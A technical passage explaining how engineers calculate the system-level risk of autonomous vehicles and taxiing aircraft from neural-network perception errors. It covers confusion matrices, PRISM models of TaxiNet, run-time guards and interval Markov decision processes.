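The paper gives the car's probability of stopping as 0.895, but the decimal point is misplaced and the correct figure is about 9%. The probability of ten correct labels in a row is only 1.7%. The car is about five times as likely to stop because confusing a pedestrian with an object is harmless until the final step.

Developers of safety-critical systems often aim for high recall, the share of real pedestrians that the network labels as pedestrians. This usually lowers precision, the share of "pedestrian" labels that are correct. In the example, higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was none, which breaks another requirement. Maximising either measure could not satisfy every requirement.

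The calculation can also be reversed to derive a requirement on the network from a requirement on the car. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* gives an example in which the car must behave safely towards a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1*d*), where *d* is the distance to the crossing, from 1 to 10 units. The network must then detect pedestrians at a rate of at least 1.02 − 0.063*d* or 0.6, whichever is higher. At a distance of one unit, the car's required safety probability is 89.1% and the network's required detection rate is 95.7%.

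### What the labels count

A confusion matrix for object detection usually counts objects. If ten pedestrians are waiting and the network detects two, the matrix records eight misses. A car that stops for any pedestrian would still stop, so those misses need not affect safety. In *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022) proposed using logical propositions such as "there is a pedestrian" as labels instead. The matrix then records one correct reading for the whole group.

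The choice of label also affects how the Markov chain handles groups of objects. With object labels, the model multiplies the probabilities for the separate objects, which assumes that the network misses each one independently. If it misses each of three pedestrians 20% of the time, the calculated chance of missing all three is 0.8%. In the dark, however, the network may miss all three together, and the true chance could be as high as 20%. Proposition labels avoid the multiplication because the engineers count such scenes directly.

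The 2022 paper also introduced separate matrices for different distances, since networks detect nearby objects better than distant ones. To compare the options, the researchers ran YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection of images, on 85 scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. A revised version, *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023), gives corrected counts, which show that the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%) within 10 metres. In the 81 images where pedestrians were the only objects in that range, it correctly reported a pedestrian 22 times (27%).

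These choices changed the calculated probability that the whole car meets its requirements, although the detector and controller stayed the same. Proposition labels gave a higher probability than object labels. Using a separate matrix for each distance roughly doubled the probability at low speeds. A slow car can wait until it is close to a pedestrian before braking, so the result depends on how well the network detects nearby pedestrians, but a single matrix also counts the many distant ones the network misses.

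Even so, the probability was only about 20% at a maximum speed of one cell per step. A car that slow can stop in a single step, so its success depends almost entirely on the last label. The model has no tracking, so after a single missed detection the car acts as if the pedestrian were not there. When the researchers varied the detection rate, the probability of meeting the requirements was close to 1 at rates above 99%.

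Proposition labels can also be too lenient. Suppose one pedestrian stands in front of the car and another behind it, both within 10 metres. If the network detects only the one behind, "there is a pedestrian" is true and the matrix records a correct reading, but the car may hit the person in front. The thesis chapter addresses this by dividing the car's surroundings into patches about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of a car, and checking the proposition in each patch.

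It tests the change on PointPillars, a detector that uses lidar instead of a camera. Within 10 metres, the three ways of counting give these rates for the same detector:

| What one count represents | Correct readings |
|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 63.6% |
| The whole area within 10 m, containing only pedestrians | 71.7% |
| One patch, containing only pedestrians | 64.6% |

The calculated probability that the car stops for a pedestrian was highest when each count covered the whole area, lower when it covered a patch, and lowest when pedestrians were counted individually. The right patch size depends on the planner, the software that chooses the car's route and speed. If the planner treats two places differently, a detection in one should not make up for a miss in the other.

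## Calculating the risk of leaving the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the risk of an accident by combining the error probabilities with a controller and a set of rules for how the aircraft moves.

### The controller and the movement rules

The controller has three commands: turn left, go straight and turn right. It treats the near and far bands on the same side of the line alike, so its choice depends on nine combinations of estimated position and heading:

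| Estimated position | Estimated heading: left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right of the line | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The aircraft's true heading and the command then determine where it goes:

| True heading | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
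| Left | exceeds the heading limit | moves one band left, still pointing left | stays in its band, now straight |
| Straight | moves one band left, now pointing left | no change | moves one band right, now pointing right |
| Right | stays in its band, now straight | moves one band right, still pointing right | exceeds the heading limit |

An aircraft that moves outwards from a far band has left the taxiway. A run ends at the first failure of either kind.

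With perfect estimates, these rules are safe whichever of the 15 combinations of position and heading the aircraft starts in, so every accident in the full model begins with a wrong estimate. For example, an aircraft at the far left and pointing left turns right twice, first to straighten up and then to head back towards the line. It goes straight until it reaches the centre band, then turns left to line up. In their later study of requirements on the network, Păsăreanu and colleagues checked a nearly identical model with three position bands and found no failures when perception was perfect.

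### One turn of the loop

The study starts the aircraft in the centre band, pointing straight. The confusion matrix for position then gives a probability of 0.010 that the network places it left of the line, 0.842 that it places it in the centre and 0.148 that it places it to the right. The matrix for heading gives 0.304 for "left", 0.675 for "straight" and 0.021 for "right". Because the model treats the two errors as independent, the probability of each combination is the product of the two:

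| Estimated position | Estimated heading: left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | 0.003, turn right | 0.007, turn right | 0.0002, go straight |
| Centre | 0.256, turn right | 0.568, go straight | 0.018, turn left |
| Right of the line | 0.045, go straight | 0.100, turn left | 0.003, turn left |

Adding the cells with the same command gives a probability of 0.266 for turning right, 0.121 for turning left and 0.614 for going straight. The aircraft moves accordingly, and the next iteration of the loop uses the rows of the confusion matrices for its new position and heading.

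The same steps apply to every state. Write π for the controller and *f* for the dynamics, as Peper and colleagues do, and α_cte and α_he for the two tables of error probabilities. The probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* is:

P(*s*, *s′*) = sum of α_cte(*cte*, *cte_est*) × α_he(*he*, *he_est*), over all estimates for which *f*(*s*, π(*cte_est*, *he_est*)) = *s′*

For this controller, the probability of a right turn reduces to two terms:

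P(turn right) = P(estimated left of the line) × P(not estimated as pointing right) + P(estimated in the centre) × P(estimated as pointing left)

For the centred, straight aircraft, this is 0.010 × 0.979 + 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.266. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, because the network classifies 30% of straight headings as "left".

### Two failures worked out by hand

The following figures are a fresh calculation from the published probabilities, and the study itself does not print them.

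The quickest way to exceed the heading limit takes two movements. The centred aircraft first turns right by mistake, with probability 0.266, which puts it in the near-right band and pointing right. It should now turn left. It turns right again if the network places it in the centre and estimates that it points left, which has a probability of 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.036. A small chance that the network places it on the wrong side of the line brings the total to 0.037. The probability of both mistakes is:

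0.2658 × 0.0368 = 0.0098, or 0.98%

The same failure to the left has a probability of only about 0.0005%, so almost all of the risk is on the right. The network makes the first mistake fairly often on the left too, but in the test it never classified a left-pointing aircraft as pointing right.

Leaving the taxiway takes at least three movements, since the aircraft must cross from the centre band to the near band, then to the far band, and then over the edge. The likeliest route again begins with a mistaken right turn. In the near-right band and pointing right, the aircraft drifts outwards if the controller goes straight. This happens mainly in two ways: the network estimates that the aircraft is centred and straight (0.128), or it correctly places it to the right but estimates that it already points left (0.071). These and a negligible third case add up to 0.199. In the far-right band, the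 probability of going straight is 0.172, so the whole route has a probability of:

0.2658 × 0.1989 × 0.1718 = 0.0091, or 0.91%

The equivalent route to the left adds less than 0.01%.

### Results over longer horizons

Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM to calculate both probabilities over a range of horizons, and they present the results as graphs. A horizon of *N* in their code allows *N* − 1 movements. Recalculating the model from the printed code gives these values for the system without a run-time guard:

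| Horizon *N* | Movements | Leaves the taxiway | Exceeds the heading limit | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 7.1% | 8.6% | 15.6% |
| 30 | 29 | 21% | 25.5% | 47% |

After the first few movements, the risk per movement becomes nearly constant. At each movement, about 1% of the aircraft still taxiing leave the taxiway and about 1.2% exceed the heading limit. The team's graphs show lower probabilities of both failures when a guard rejects images the network is likely to misread.

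The calculation is fast because the model is small. For a horizon of 30, PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds per query on a laptop.

A 47% chance of failure within 29 movements would rule out any practical use, but Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that a short horizon is enough because the camera system only steers from one waypoint to the next. A separate planning layer sets these waypoints along the aircraft's route.

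The argument holds for a single segment that starts with the aircraft centred and pointing straight, but reaching a waypoint does not restore that position. After three movements in the model, only 24% of the aircraft still taxiing are centred and straight. The others start the next segment off the line or at an angle, which raises the average risk of failure over the next three movements from 2.6% to 7.2% for all surviving aircraft. Over a route of ten such segments, the total risk would be 23% if the aircraft started each one centred and straight, but it is 48% if each segment begins where the last one ended. To apply the single-segment result to a whole route, engineers would need evidence that something realigns the aircraft at each waypoint.

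### What Boeing's developers learned

The confusion matrices showed Boeing where the network errs, and the closed-loop model adds information about which of those errors cause accidents. To see how much this can differ from accuracy, suppose the developers could make one of two improvements to the heading estimates. In the first, the network misclassifies a straight aircraft as pointing left only as often as it now misclassifies one as pointing right, which means 148 times in the test instead of 2,139. In the second, it classifies the 211 right-pointing aircraft that it took for left-pointing as "straight", which is still wrong but less so. A recalculation gives:

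| Heading estimates | Accuracy for heading | Exceeds the heading limit within 2 movements | Leaves the taxiway within 3 movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 70.0% | 0.98% | 0.91% |
| Fewer straight aircraft classified as "left" | 87.9% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 211 right-pointing aircraft classified as "straight" | 70.0% | below 0.02% | 0.51% |

The second improvement leaves accuracy unchanged but reduces the short-term risk of exceeding the heading limit by a factor of more than 50. It does much less to keep the aircraft on the taxiway, because an aircraft that is pointing to the right and steers straight ahead still drifts outwards. Which improvement is better depends on which failure the developers most want to prevent.

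According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, Boeing was more interested in trends than in the exact probabilities, because the system was at an early stage. One trend was that a better-performing network would make the whole system safer. The company also wanted to know how analyzing the network on its own contributes to analyzing the complete system.

Focusing on trends also makes sense because the model is simple. Boeing was retraining the network, so any exact figure would soon have been out of date. Comparisons between two networks are likely to be more reliable than the risk calculated for either one, since both calculations use the same controller and movement rules. If those rules exaggerate the risk for both networks, the safer network may still have the lower calculated risk. This is not guaranteed, because a simplification can affect one kind of error more than another.

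Boeing was also using results from the later study to help specify what the network must do. These results, by Păsăreanu and colleagues, are requirements on individual estimates. One applies when the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing right. The network may then estimate that the aircraft is in the centre and pointing right, or to the right and pointing either straight or right. All three estimates are acceptable because each makes the controller turn left.

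This requirement is much easier to meet than full accuracy. With the five-band tables, when the aircraft is at the far right and pointing right, the network correctly estimates both the band and the heading only 18% of the time, but its estimate leads to the correct left turn 80% of the time. The other 20% of estimates are the errors that matter for safety in that position.

### Speed, steering and inertia

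The movement rules contain no speed and no unit of time. An aircraft pointing left or right moves exactly one band per turn of the loop when it goes straight, whatever its angle within the heading bin. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, modelled the same taxiing task with continuous equations:

*p* ← *p* + *v* × Δ*t* × sin *θ*

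*θ* ← *θ* + (*v* ÷ *L*) × Δ*t* × tan *φ*

Here *p* is the cross-track position, *θ* the heading error, *φ* the steering angle and Δ*t* the time step. The speed *v* is 5 metres per second, and the distance *L* between the front and back wheels is 5 metres.

With these equations, an aircraft at the 35-degree limit moves sideways at 2.9 metres per second and crosses a 3.2-metre band in 1.1 seconds. At 11.7 degrees, where the "right" bin begins, crossing takes 3.2 seconds. If each pass through the loop lasts as long as it takes to cross a band, 29 movements could last from about half a minute to a minute and a half. A failure probability for a horizon of 30 is therefore hard to convert into a risk per minute or per flight.

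The coarse rules can also hide a danger. An aircraft pointing 10 degrees to the right counts as straight, and in the model it stays in its band as long as the controller steers straight. At 5 metres per second, the real aircraft would travel from the centre line to the edge of the taxiway in about nine seconds.

For brief errors, the rules probably exaggerate the risk. The controller that Katz and colleagues analysed steers in proportion to the estimated errors:

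*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

If the network's position estimate is wrong by 3 metres, the steering angle changes by about 2.2 degrees, which turns the aircraft by about 2.2 degrees per second. Even without correction from the heading term, the error would have to last more than five seconds to turn an aircraft that is heading straight out of the "straight" bin. In the coarse model, however, one wrong estimate is enough to change the heading bin and move the aircraft a whole band to the side. Proportional steering remains common in research on this problem, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses it for its taxiing benchmark.

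A controller with only three commands also cannot show the effect of steering too hard. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), a controller that reacts strongly to the estimated cross-track error over-corrects when that estimate is wrong and drives the aircraft off the runway. Another that reacts strongly to the estimated heading lets the aircraft drift off course while its estimates show it aligned with the centre line. Developers could reduce both risks by adjusting the controller without changing the network, but the coarse model has no steering strength to adjust.

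Neither the coarse rules nor the continuous equations include inertia. In both, the aircraft responds to a command at once, whereas a real nose wheel takes time to turn and a heavy aircraft takes time to change direction. With this delay, an aircraft could move further off the line after a wrong estimate, but a mistake that lasts for only one image could also have less effect.

The coarse model also assumes that every command has its intended effect. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) relaxes this assumption in a PRISM model of the taxiing task, where a movement succeeds with probability 0.9 and two other outcomes each have probability 0.05. These outcomes can represent the effects of wind or a slippery surface, but the resulting risk can describe a real aircraft only after someone measures how often commands fail.

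Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer bins and to validate their models with simulations. Finer bins also require new movement rules, because if the aircraft still moved exactly one bin per time step, halving the bin width would halve its sideways speed.

### Starting away from the centre line

Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describes the task as a "simple scenario" in which the aircraft starts from an initial state and follows a straight line for a limited number of steps. Starting in the centre lowers the risk, because the network is most accurate there and the aircraft would leave the taxiway only after several mistakes. The same model gives a much higher risk for other starting positions.

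An aircraft at the far left and parallel to the line should turn right, and the controller makes it do so with probability 0.72. The aircraft is then in the near-left band, pointing right towards the centre, and should go straight. But with probability 0.25, the network's estimates cause a second right turn, which takes the aircraft past the heading limit. The chance of this failure within two movements is about 18%, compared with 0.98% for an aircraft that starts in the centre.

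An aircraft that starts at the far right of the taxiway, parallel to the centreline, has a 10% chance of going over the edge within two movements. If it starts at the centre instead, it cannot reach the edge that quickly.

In simulations by Fremont and colleagues, the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. The runs included many difficult starts that the PRISM analysis leaves out, with the aircraft pointing up to 30 degrees away from the line. The simulations and the PRISM analysis also used different networks, controllers and definitions of a time step, so neither set of figures can confirm the other.

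In principle, engineers can easily remove the fixed start by calculating the risk from each of the 15 combinations of position and heading, then weighting the results by how often the aircraft starts in each. Watson and colleagues extended the TaxiNet model to calculate the probability of an error for any starting distribution. The distribution has to come from records of where aircraft are when the camera system takes control.

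## Rejecting images the network is likely to misread

When TaxiNet misreads an image, the values of its internal neurons often follow recognisable patterns. Păsăreanu and colleagues use these patterns in a run-time guard, a check during operation that rejects images the network is likely to misread.

### Mining rules from the network

The team found the patterns with Prophecy, a tool whose current form is described in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025). They first ran TaxiNet on 5,554 images with known true states, separate from the 11,108 test images. For each image they recorded the values of the 160 neurons in the three dense layers, and whether the estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or more than 5 degrees.

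Prophecy then built a decision tree, which divides the images by a series of threshold tests, such as whether neuron 85 in the first dense layer has a value of −0.998 or less. Each path through the tree that ends in a group containing only wrong estimates becomes a rule. One rule has eight conditions on seven neurons, and 755 of the 5,554 images met all of them. TaxiNet's estimate was wrong for all 755.

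A rule always fits the images that produced it, but it may do worse on new ones. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a rule for detecting when a network misreads handwritten digits. The rule made no false alarms on the original images, but on new images, only 80% of those it flagged were misread, and it caught only 30% of all misreadings. Just 54 images supported that rule. For TaxiNet, the team reduced this risk by using only rules that a large number of images supported.

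The guard takes little extra time, because the network calculates the neuron values anyway. But it needs access to the inside of the network, so a supplier that wants to keep its design secret would have to build the guard itself.

### Retaking the image

If an image meets the conditions of any selected rule, it fails the check and the system takes another image. After *M* failures in a row (10 in the published model), the system aborts and hands control to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot.

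The guard adds one probability to the model, the pass rate β:

β = probability that an image passes ≈ 9,125 ÷ 11,108 = 0.821

It also changes the perception abstraction, because the controller now receives estimates only from images that pass:

α_pass(*s*, *s_est*) = probability that *p*(image) = *s_est*, given that the image passes

The team estimates α_pass as before, but from a confusion matrix that counts only passing images.

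The model uses the same pass rate for every state, although in the test 95% of images passed when the aircraft pointed left and only 79% when it pointed straight. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a separate rate for each state would be more precise.

### The guarded results

The guard rejected 1,983 images, or 17.9%. On the accepted images, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.8% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading, and the average errors fell from 1.185 to 1.07 metres and from 7.86 to 6.39 degrees. These averages imply much larger errors on the rejected images, about 1.7 metres and 14.6 degrees. But the average errors on the accepted images still exceed the 1 metre and 5 degrees that the rules treat as misbehaviour, so many bad estimates get through.

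The same is true of heading. The network put 3,333 images in the wrong heading class, and 2,190 of these still pass the guard. The guard also rejects 840 images that the network put in the correct heading class, although some of these may have had a bad position estimate.

Its effect differs from one error to another:

| Error | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Right-pointing aircraft classified as pointing left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
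| Straight aircraft classified as pointing left | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| Centred aircraft placed right of the line | 14.8% | 8.1% |
| Near-right aircraft placed in the centre | 33.9% | 36.9% |

The first error in the table is the most dangerous for heading, and the guard cuts its rate by more than half. The last error in the table becomes more common with the guard. For aircraft in the near-right band, the guard rejected 353 correct position estimates and only 50 that wrongly placed the aircraft in the centre.

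The quickest way to exceed the heading limit is still two mistaken right turns. With the guarded table, the probability of the first is 0.010 × 0.977 + 0.909 × 0.250 = 0.237, compared with 0.266 before. The second falls from 0.037 to 0.018, mainly because the network now classifies fewer right-pointing aircraft as pointing left. Together:

0.2370 × 0.0181 = 0.0043, or 0.43%

Without the guard, this risk was 0.98%. Recalculating the whole model from the printed probabilities, and leaving out aborts, gives these values for longer runs:

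| Movements | Leaves the taxiway, with guard | Exceeds the heading limit, with guard | Either failure, with guard | Either failure, without guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 9 | 4.1% | 4.0% | 8.1% | 15.6% |
| 29 | 14% | 13% | 27% | 47% |

The guard roughly halves the risk, although it raises accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points. The remaining risk is still far too high for practical use.

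### Are the retakes independent?

Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the system very rarely aborts, which they take as evidence that the fail-safe mechanism works well. In their model each image fails the check with probability 0.179, so the probability of ten failures in a row is:

0.179¹⁰ ≈ 0.000000034, or about 3 in 100 million

Over a run of 30 estimates, that is about one abort in a million runs. The multiplication is valid only if each retake is an independent draw from the full range of light and weather. But the camera takes the next image moments later from almost the same place, so any fog or lens dirt will still be there. An identical image would certainly fail again, because the neurons would have the same values.

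Suppose an aircraft spends a tenth of its time in fog. The guard rejects 90% of images in fog and 10% in clear air, which makes 18% overall, almost exactly the measured rate. If the fog lasts through all ten attempts, the probability of an abort is:

0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.035, or 3.5%

This is a million times the figure from the model, with almost the same pass rate. The published counts include only the total number of rejections, so we cannot tell from them which case is closer to the truth. To find out, engineers would need to count how often rejections follow one another in recordings of real taxiing.

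Lasting fog also affects the risk of an accident. The model replaces each rejected image with a new one drawn from the average mix of conditions, so in this example foggy images would supply only 1.2% of the estimates that reach the controller. If the fog persists, the system keeps taking images until a foggy one passes, and the share rises to 6.7%. The guarded table then understates the risk if the network misreads the foggy images that pass more often than clear ones.

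Waiting longer between attempts would make the images less alike, but the aircraft would travel further without a new steering command. At 5 metres per second, the speed Katz and colleagues used, it would travel 10 metres during a two-second delay. The model leaves this out because its aircraft does not move until an image passes.

### Building the check into the controller

A guard that only accepts or rejects estimates discards every one that fails the check, including many that are correct. DeepDECS lets the controller use both the estimate and the result of the check. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues introduced the method in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022), and the published version is *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024).

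Engineers run one or more checks on every item in the test set and group the items by their results. One check gives two groups, two checks give four, and each group gets its own confusion matrix. If *C_v* is the matrix for items with check result *v*, the model uses:

Pr(estimate *k′* and result *v*, given true class *k*) = *C_v*(*k*, *k′*) ÷ (number of test items of class *k*)

These probabilities go into a Markov chain in which the controller's decisions are still unknown. The controller has a separate setting for each combination of estimate and check result. A search program tries many settings, PRISM calculates the outcome of each, and the program keeps those that meet the requirements with the best trade-offs.

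In one application, a mobile robot must decide whether to wait or drive on when another vehicle may cross its path. It must finish its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.9, and preferably without waiting too long. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the check passes if the network's confidence, after calibration, is at least 80%. The counts from 49,000 simulated test cases give:

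| True situation | "Collision", passes | "Collision", fails | "Clear", passes | "Clear", fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 41.0% | 49.6% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Not on a collision course | 2.9% | 19.5% | 57.9% | 19.8% |

When there is no danger, the network is right 95% of the time if the check passes but only 50% of the time if the check fails. The controller has four settings, one for each column, and each is the probability that the robot waits in that case, so the controller can respond differently to a warning that passes the check and one that fails it.

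Calinescu and colleagues tested a second check, local robustness, which determines whether a small change to the input could change the network's prediction. In simulations of the robot and of a system that alerts inattentive drivers, using either check gave clearly better trade-offs than using neither, and using both improved them only slightly more. The checks took between 0.2 and 110 milliseconds per prediction on a laptop.

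The team proved that an extra check can never make the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore it. Even a check that is always wrong would help, because the controller could do the opposite. The proof assumes the probabilities are known, but in practice they are estimated from test data. Each extra check doubles the number of confusion matrices to estimate from the same data, so the individual estimates become less reliable.

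DeepDECS does not solve the problem of repeated failures either, because its robot model treats each new prediction after a wait as independent of earlier ones. Like the TaxiNet analysis, DeepDECS assumes that the mix of conditions stays the same. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method so that the system can generate a new controller during operation after its network changes.

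### False alarms and missed errors in recent monitors

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway during landing. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits for a normal approach. Another rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or edge content is unusual compared with the training images. The third checks for unusual values inside the network, as the TaxiNet guard does.

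The test set had 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The table gives the results as shares of all images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the other columns. The bottom row gives the same measures for the TaxiNet guard, based only on errors in the heading class.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Error rate among accepted images |
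|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach limits | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |
| TaxiNet guard (heading) | 10.3% | 19.7% | 7.6% | 24.0% |

The three monitors together catch almost half of the errors, but three out of four rejections are false alarms. They reject so many good images that the error rate among accepted ones falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. This rate matters most for a system that retakes the image until one passes. The monitor of internal values alone achieves nearly the same rate with about a quarter of the rejections. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for safety-critical use.

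They also added artificial fog to the test images. In the heaviest fog, the appearance monitor rejected 95% of images, compared with 19% of the originals. At that rate, the probability of ten rejections in a row would be about 58%, even if the retakes were otherwise independent. The monitor of internal values rejected only 17% and missed nearly three-quarters of the network's errors. A guard using this monitor might seldom abort in fog because it misses most of the errors.

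Other recent work changes what the monitor reports. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns readable fuzzy rules that show engineers which conditions make perception untrustworthy. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, the network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. The team uses separate images to adjust the size of the sets so that each contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A "shield" then allows only actions that are safe enough for every state in the set.

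In a simulated taxiing task, the shield generally reduced the probability of failure compared with a shield that used a single estimate. Raising the chosen probability to 99% or more made the sets larger, and the system often got stuck because no action was safe enough for all the states in the set. The 95% guarantee holds only if the images used for the adjustment resemble those in operation. The shield can make them differ, because it changes where the vehicle goes and therefore what its camera records.

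The TaxiNet rules treat all large errors alike, including those that would not change the steering command. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, instead trained a detector on images taken at positions from which the complete taxiing system would later leave the runway. When the detector flags an image, a fallback controller takes over. In their simulations, this detector worked better than ones based on prediction error size or the network's uncertainty.

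## Allowing for limited data and coarse states

The risk calculations for the taxiing aircraft assume that every entry in the confusion matrices is exact, but the entries can be wrong for two reasons. The first is sampling error, because engineers count mistakes in a limited number of images and another set would give different counts. The second is variation within a bin. The far-right band of the taxiway runs from 4.8 to 8 metres off the line, and the network may err much more often at 7.9 metres than at 4.9. More images reduce sampling error by making the band's average error rate more precise, but an aircraft that stays close to the grass may still face a rate well above that average.

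### What zero errors can hide

Păsăreanu and colleagues addressed sampling error with FACT, a probabilistic model checker that calculates confidence intervals. FACT takes a Markov chain in which every estimated probability is an unknown, the counts from the confusion matrices, and a confidence level. It returns a range for the probability of failure. A confidence level of 95% means that if engineers repeated the procedure on many fresh sets of images, at least 95% of the ranges would contain the true probability.

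The team calculated ranges at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and they were narrower for the system with the run-time guard. Within a two-hour limit, FACT reached a horizon of only 4, or three movements. It is much slower than PRISM because it keeps the unknown probabilities as symbols in formulas that grow with every turn of the loop. The team also tried fPMC, a newer program designed to scale better, but it was not yet mature enough for their models.

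The printed FACT code for the unguarded system also mistakenly swaps two counts from the confusion matrix, where the network places 40 of the centred aircraft to the left of the line and 604 to the right. The swap raises the calculated chance of leaving the taxiway within three movements from 0.9% to about 1.4%. If the team ran the code as printed, its ranges for the unguarded system are too high and exaggerate the benefit of the guard.

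The FACT analysis also ignores every transition that never occurred in the test. For example, TaxiNet never classified a left-pointing aircraft as pointing right in 2,101 images. If the true rate of this error is *r*, the probability of seeing none is:

(1 − *r*)²¹⁰¹

This equals 5% when *r* is 0.14%, so at 95% confidence the data rule out only rates above 0.14%. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives almost the same answer.

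Including this error at a rate of 0.14% raises the chance of exceeding the heading limit to the left within two movements roughly twentyfold, from about 0.0005% with the published probabilities to about 0.011%. This hardly matters for TaxiNet, because the chance of exceeding the limit to the right is nearly 1%, but it could matter a great deal for a much better network, where most of the remaining risk might come from errors too rare to appear in the test.

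### Finding the worst probabilities

An interval Markov decision process gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a fixed value. The probabilities of the transitions out of a state can take any values within their bounds, as long as they add up to 1. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it can also leave choices open. Peper and colleagues explain that the model checker must then find both the worst way to settle those choices and the worst probabilities within the intervals. PRISM and Storm can do this.

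The calculation still works backwards from the failure, so at each step the program already has the risk from every possible next state. It first gives each next state its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous next state until that state reaches its upper bound, then to the second most dangerous, and so on. Reversing the order gives the best case. Suppose an aircraft on the toy taxiway could move to any of three places:

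| Next state | Risk from there | Allowed probability | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 100% | 5–15% | 15% | 5% |
| Edge | 20% | 10–30% | 25% | 15% |
| Centre | 5% | 60–80% | 60% | 80% |

The total risk is 23% in the worst case and 12% in the best. Each update needs only one sorting step more than it would in a model with fixed probabilities, so long horizons cause no difficulty.

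Moderate uncertainty about the error rates can make the risk over a whole run much more uncertain. On the toy taxiway, if the controller recovers, a network that misreads 10% of images in both zones has a 23.5% chance of taking the aircraft onto the grass within 30 images. Suppose the engineers estimated that rate by counting 50 errors in 500 images from each zone. At 95% confidence for both zones together, each rate could lie between 7.2% and 13.4%, and the risk of reaching the grass could lie between 13% and 38%.

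The program can choose different probabilities each time the model visits a state. This is too pessimistic for sampling error, because the true average rate is fixed, though unknown. But it suits variation within a bin, since the vehicle may be in a different part of the bin on each visit.

Probability intervals that begin at zero need care when the analysis has no time limit. Even a very rare error will then eventually occur, so the difference between zero and a tiny probability can change the result. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, note that no finite number of samples can rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability. A guarantee without a time limit therefore needs extra information, such as a list of the transitions that can occur. Over a fixed horizon, an unseen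 transition adds only a small risk if the upper bound on its probability is small.

Cleaveland and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every lower bound in their models to be above zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also covers intervals that start at zero. These can arise when engineers overestimate how far a system can move in one step and so include transitions that never appear in the data.

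### Building a conservative model

A model is conservative if its calculated range of safety probabilities contains the true probability, so its lower bound never overstates safety. Cleaveland and colleagues developed a method for building such models and applied it to automatic braking, where a car approaches an obstacle and a network either detects or misses it at each step. They combined a model of the detector with a model of the controller and the car's movement to form an interval Markov decision process.

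The team first divides the car's states into bins and counts how often the network detects the obstacle in each. It then calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin. If the network detects the obstacle in *k* of *n* images, and *a* is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong, then:

- the lower bound is the rate at which *k* or more detections would have a probability of only *a*/2
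- the upper bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer detections would have a probability of only *a*/2

For example, TaxiNet classified 211 of 1,972 right-pointing aircraft as pointing left, a rate of 10.7%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 12%. The method for computing the interval is valid for any true rate and any number of independent images, including small samples and rates close to zero.

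All the intervals must be correct at the same time. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, a model with 50 bins will probably contain at least one wrong interval. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore divide the total allowed error probability, α, equally among the bins. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, which is α. With 50 bins and an α of 5%, each interval needs 99.9% confidence and is about 1.7 times as wide as a 95% interval.

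The algorithm printed by Peper and colleagues divides the allowance among the possible estimates for one state but not among the states, and this weakens the guarantee. With the 11 possible estimates and 1,073 states in their example, a 95% setting gives 95% confidence for each state separately, which is much weaker than 95% for the whole model. The algorithm also calculates intervals only for estimates that occur in the data, so it does not cover errors that never appeared.

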